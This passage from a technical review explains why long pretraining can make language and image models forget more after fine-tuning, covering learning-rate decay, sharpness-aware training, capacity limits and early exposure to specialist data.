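Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ², but it also lets the noise disturb another feature, which adds 2dγ²σ to the loss. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5, so learning a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.24, and learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Since the weak features are learned last, the harm comes late in pretraining.

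Fine-tuning works much the same way in this network. A feature with strength σ in the pretraining task stays at zero if pretraining never learned it, which adds σ² to the pretraining loss. If pretraining did learn it, fine-tuning moves it to the strength σ′ that the new task requires, which adds (σ′ − σ)² instead. When σ′ is more than twice σ, the pretraining loss is higher than if the network had never learned the feature. Penalising changes to the weights delays this point, but the network then learns the new task less well.

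Longer pretraining may affect image models and language models differently. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested how easily a small disturbance during fine-tuning leads a model to a different solution. Longer pretraining made small image models more stable, but it could make the language models BERT and OLMo less stable.

### Learning-rate decay

Later OLMo versions have trained on more tokens, but also at lower learning rates, because developers usually lower the rate as pretraining goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay drives the effect by increasing sharpness. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the model's weights. In plain gradient descent, it tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cutting η from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this value from 2,000 to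 20,000.

Two of the models Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when it fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same time. They measured sharpness by how much a model's predictions changed after adding noise to its weights, which is nearly what Springer and colleagues had measured. Rofin and colleagues add the timing of the change, a sudden jump that a count of tokens would not predict.

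They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models are also a partial counterexample, because the learning rate decayed to zero for all of them and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, so decay could contribute there too.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the pretraining itself. They start from an approximation that holds for small changes to the weights:

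increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

Penalties on weight changes reduce how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Watts and colleagues instead tried to reduce the curvature of the loss, partly with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which updates the weights at each step using the gradient from a nearby point where the loss is higher. In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and 0.1 after SAM, when both versions had the same loss on the code. For a billion-weight OLMo-2 model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, a short extra stage with SAM reduced forgetting after maths training by 31 percent.

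They also varied the length of the decay. A decay over the last 20 percent of pretraining gave the best model before fine-tuning, but a 5 percent decay, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance of learning and forgetting. Rofin and colleagues lacked this kind of controlled evidence, though it covers only small models.

The fine-tuning recipe matters for language models as it does for CLIP. Across four billion-weight models, Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning at lower learning rates preserved more general ability at the same training loss. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that moving gradually from the pretraining objective to the new one reduced the damage from overtraining. Mixing in some pretraining data throughout also helped.

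### Running out of room

A model may also forget because it has no spare capacity to store new information. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. They pretrained models with 6 million weights on English text, using from about 20 to as many as 17,000 tokens per weight, and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. During fine-tuning, they used a KL penalty on text the model had generated to limit changes to its old predictions. The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English, however strong the penalty.

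Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which would fit the absence of overtraining in OLMo-7B. But the penalty on old predictions made a bigger difference than size, and it allowed a high learning rate without much forgetting.

Limited capacity is unlikely to have caused the 38-point drop in ImageNet-RIB. A network with no spare capacity should lose something under any fine-tuning recipe, yet the LAION-2B model fitted nearly all of its new images with AdamW and lost less than 5 points. Remembering old data also doesn't guarantee robustness on the new task. In Andreassen and colleagues' replay experiments, a network lost its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 even though it kept most of its ImageNet accuracy.

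### Seeing the data earlier

Robustness after fine-tuning may depend on when a model learns something as well as how much it learns. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained language models in three stages: general web text, then a specialist subject such as music, then another such as chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the music data into the first stage. The resulting models were about as good at music as the others after the second stage, but kept more of that ability after the chemistry stage. This happened in models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters.

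These models had also trained on more music in total, so the team tested whether timing alone mattered by fixing the total amount and varying only how it was split between the stages. Using all of it in the second stage gave the best music results immediately afterward, but models that had trained on some of it during pretraining retained more after training on chemistry.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a linear network much like Springer and colleagues'. If pretraining includes music, the network can develop features used only for music. Later training on chemistry leaves these features unchanged because chemistry never activates them. Otherwise, the second stage has to alter features that music shares with everything else, and training on chemistry then alters them again. Kumar and colleagues' theory also relies on the fact that training doesn't change features in directions missing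 from its data, but in their theory this does harm rather than protecting what was learned.

The protection would probably not extend to a core feature that competes with a shortcut. Fine-tuning a model on photographs of cows on grass can change the features that detect the cow's shape, because the shape is in every picture.
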